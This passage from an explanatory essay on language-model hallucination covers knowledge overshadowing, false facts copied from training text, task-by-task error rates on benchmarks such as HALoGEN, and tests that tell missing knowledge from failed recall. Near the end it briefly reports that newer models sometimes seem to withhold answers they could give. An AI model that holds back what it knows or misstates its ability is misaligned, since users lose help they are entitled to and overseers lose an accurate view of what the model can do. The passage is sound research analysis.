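If the ratio is what matters, a fact can become harder for a model to produce when a rival fact becomes more common, even if the first fact's coverage hasn't changed. Counting how often each paper appears in the training data would not reveal this. Larger models also showed more overshadowing in these experiments, although Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models learn rare facts better. A large model might store more rare facts and still generalise more strongly from common ones.

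The DeepSeek example doesn't establish that the model had stored Tay's authorship. A decoding method that the researchers built provides better evidence that models often do have the overshadowed fact. The software computes the probabilities twice, once with the full request and once with the distinctive words hidden, and picks the answer that gains most from those words. With made-up numbers for the scaling-laws question:

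| Answer | Full title | Distinctive words hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Tay | 30% | 2% | 15 |

Greedy decoding would output Kaplan, while the new method outputs Tay. On one set of overshadowed facts, the new method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% without adding any information. Some of the gain could be luck, since ruling out the most probable answer when it is wrong also improves a guess.

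Researchers can also look for overshadowing before any error occurs. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a check that deletes the distinctive words from a request. If the model's probabilities hardly change, those words had little influence.

Overshadowing can override even information in the request itself, contrary to Prediction 5. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is dead, rather than having an even chance of survival. GPT-4o put the chance that the cat was alive at 0% when the question was short, but at 50% when the question described the apparatus at length, although the text still said that the cat was dead.

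### Errors copied from the training text

A model can also learn a false statement as well as a true one. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that web text contains much fabricated and outdated information, which developers can't easily remove from trillions of tokens. A model that has memorised a false reference, as one may have done with "Neuralrgb-d", should repeat it from run to run, so consistency checks will tend to miss the error.

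Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training text for the origins of errors. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, and they ran it on 14 models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 were among the newest. They sorted errors into three types:

- Type A: the training data contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the training data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context.
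- Type C: it contained neither.

Most of the evidence for type B came from software packages, the ready-made collections of code that programmers build on. A program that names a non-existent package won't run. Ravichander and colleagues had models write Python programs, then checked every package the programs named against Python's official index. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the names missing from the index appeared in training text.

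The 72% comes from only 29 names, produced by Llama 3 70B, and the researchers had to assume which text that model had learned from. Of the eight models traced, only OLMo had published training data, and its figure was the 38% (28 of 73 names). A match also doesn't prove copying, because names such as "my_class" and "container" are so typical that they would turn up in any large body of code.

Some supposedly invented package names are correct. Programmers who use the Django REST framework write "rest_framework" in their code, but the package index lists it under a different name. Ravichander and colleagues mention such mismatches, along with outdated packages and names that exist only inside one project. A project-specific name was correct in its original program but became wrong when the model used it in another.

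Type A errors are easy to mistake for errors made despite knowledge. When models named the wrong colleges for US senators, the training text usually included a Wikipedia article with the right one. That doesn't show the model had stored it, so these errors are compatible with gap-filling. The snowballing experiment, in which GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims, is better evidence of errors made despite knowledge because it tested the model rather than its training text.

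Another task uses questions about impossible events, such as a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. False text in the training data seems to matter little here, because the two people's names rarely appeared together in the training documents of models that described such meetings.

### How errors differ between tasks

GPT-4's scores on *HALoGEN* show how much the error rate depends on the task. Each score is the average share of false items in GPT-4's answers.

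| Task | False |
|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 3% |
| Naming software packages | 4% |
| Simplifying a text | 5% |
| Writing biographies | 13% |
| Giving references for false claims | 33% |
| Counting and listing items | 63% |
| Yes/no questions with a justification | 86% |

In the other two tasks, GPT-4 was asked to describe the impossible meetings and to list more items than exist. It should have refused both. It always declined to describe the meetings, but it answered 39% of the list requests, and 65% of the items it listed were wrong.

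The scores don't rank the tasks by how much knowledge was missing. The yes/no task uses the questions about primes, senators and flights from the snowballing experiment. The right answer is always "yes" for primes and always "no" for the other two. If the three kinds are equally common, a program that always answered "no" would be wrong 33% of the time, less often than any of the 14 models. Much of GPT-4's 86% error rate must therefore come from a tendency to favor one answer.

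The references task is also unusual, because Ravichander and colleagues asked for papers that support false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The right response was to refuse. GPT-4 answered 48% of these requests and OLMo answered 95%. A third of GPT-4's titles and three-quarters of OLMo's weren't in Semantic Scholar. Few real papers support such claims, so the task asks for far more references than exist, and Prediction 2 covers the result. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary literature searches. They also leave out misattributed citations, because the check accepted any real title.

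Supplying the information removed most errors in summaries, which fits Prediction 5, but some remained. Ravichander and colleagues read 100 of the remaining false statements from the better models. In 83, the model had misread the text in front of it, often by naming the wrong person or action. In only 17 had it added something from outside. Gap-filling doesn't explain misreadings such as one in *Siren's Song*, where a summary replaced a friend called Hill with someone called Lucas. It does explain an addition described in the same paper. Llama 3.1 70B was given several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and had to say which temple his mentor returned to in Japan. It answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs didn't mention.

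The next table compares the account with the evidence for five tasks, including results from earlier sections.

| Task | What gap-filling predicts | What researchers found | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lists | More inventions on obscure topics and in long lists, made of typical parts | Broadly as predicted, but some errors borrow a famous author or repeat a false reference, and models differ widely on the same request | Overshadowing, false training text, willingness to answer |
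| Biographies | More errors about obscure people and once known facts run out | Errors rose with length, mostly as predicted, but GPT-4o also changed a date that it gave in a shorter version | Failure to recall stored facts |
| Package names | Typical names where the model knows no suitable package | Many invented names occur in training text, and some are correct | Copying out of context |
| Summaries of supplied text | Almost no errors, because nothing is missing | Few errors, mostly misreadings, with more of them near the end in some models | Misreading, perhaps declining attention to the source |
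| Arithmetic | Little, because answers follow from rules | Errors increased after earlier mistakes and as answers got longer, up to a limit | Faulty calculation, answering before reasoning |

Missing information can also cause errors in tasks that don't depend on memory. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes questions about work at a computer terminal, some of which have "cannot determine" as the right answer. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of those wrong, compared with 0.9% to 2.8% in the other four categories. If the categories are equally large, nearly four-fifths of its errors came from the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o's error rates were much more even, at 47.1% for the unanswerable questions and 34% to 40% for the rest. On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 makes far fewer errors of other kinds than GPT-4o, and most of its remaining errors look like filled gaps.

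### What would count against the account?

The recall results show how easily the gap-filling account can become circular. GPT-5 had stored some facts that it couldn't recall. A defender can call these gaps by defining a gap as anything the model fails to produce for the current request, but then Prediction 6 becomes true by definition. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more references than its predecessor in the 2026 audit. A defender can say that Haiku 4.5 had stored fewer papers, but that explains nothing unless someone checks whether this is true.

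A list of obscure facts isn't an adequate check, because models know different things. *HalluHard* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, acknowledges that what counts as niche knowledge depends on each model's training data. Even the three similarly sized models that Simhi and colleagues studied differed in what they knew. Of the questions that at least one model in any pair could answer, both could answer about 64% in Natural Questions and about 82% in TriviaQA.

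In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test that classifies errors separately for each model and question. They take a question that the model got wrong, rephrase it in up to 30 ways, and also vary the instructions and the sampling. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model answers no version correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation, the label closest to what the gap-filling account means by a gap.

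The labels settled after about ten rephrasings, but they still depend on which rephrasings the researchers try. Another rephrasing can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this test. If a model with no stored answer has a 5% chance of guessing right each time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

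$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

With ten attempts it is still 40%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rephrasings gave no extra hints, but a model can guess correctly without one. In the two models they studied most closely, the typical semantic illusion produced a right answer for only 17% and 13% of the rephrasings. Rates that low could reflect either a weak memory or a series of guesses.

References would suit the test better than trivia. A model has almost no chance of guessing a paper's title, authors and page numbers together, so one fully correct answer would be strong evidence that it had stored the reference. If the same model then cited that paper incorrectly in a long review, a gap in its knowledge couldn't be the reason.

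Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. About 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, most of them without testing whether a different wording would remove the error.

### Is filling a gap a separate act?

A language model writes real and invented references by the same process. Critics can therefore object that "filling a gap" describes only whether a reference matches a real work, not anything that happens in the model.

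In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to both "hallucination" and "confabulation", because the words suggest that something unusual happens when the output is false. In their view, ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing text, and it works in the same way whether the text is true or not. They call its output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, at least of the "soft" kind, which is merely indifferent to truth. They are more cautious about whether ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

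Errors copied from training text are good evidence for their view, since pretraining treats a false reference just like a real one.

The best reply is that the same procedure can run on different information. A weather model solves the same equations for every region, but its forecasts are worse where it has no measurements. In the constructed example about night-shift nurses, the model based the Haddad reference on what it had learned about one paper and the Larsen reference on what it had learned about papers in general. Researchers can detect this difference by repeating the request.

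The objection is right that a model doesn't simply recall facts until it reaches a gap and then start inventing. Many corrupted references have the right title but made-up page numbers, and even a single token can be influenced by both a particular paper and the general pattern. Gaps are a matter of degree, and acknowledging this doesn't weaken the gap-filling account.

Indifference to truth is harder to assess because it depends on what would count as concern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares how models respond to questions about facts they haven't learned. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time rather than refusing. For the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3% to 4%. All four models predict tokens, so token prediction alone doesn't make a model invent answers. Some of the GPT-5 models' refusals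 may have involved facts they had learned, since newer models sometimes seem to withhold answers they could give.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that developers rewarded the newer models for refusing, and that a model trained to say "I don't know" at the right moments still doesn't care whether its statements are true. They may be right, but if their view fits both a model that nearly always invents an answer and one that hardly ever does, it can't explain why the two differ.
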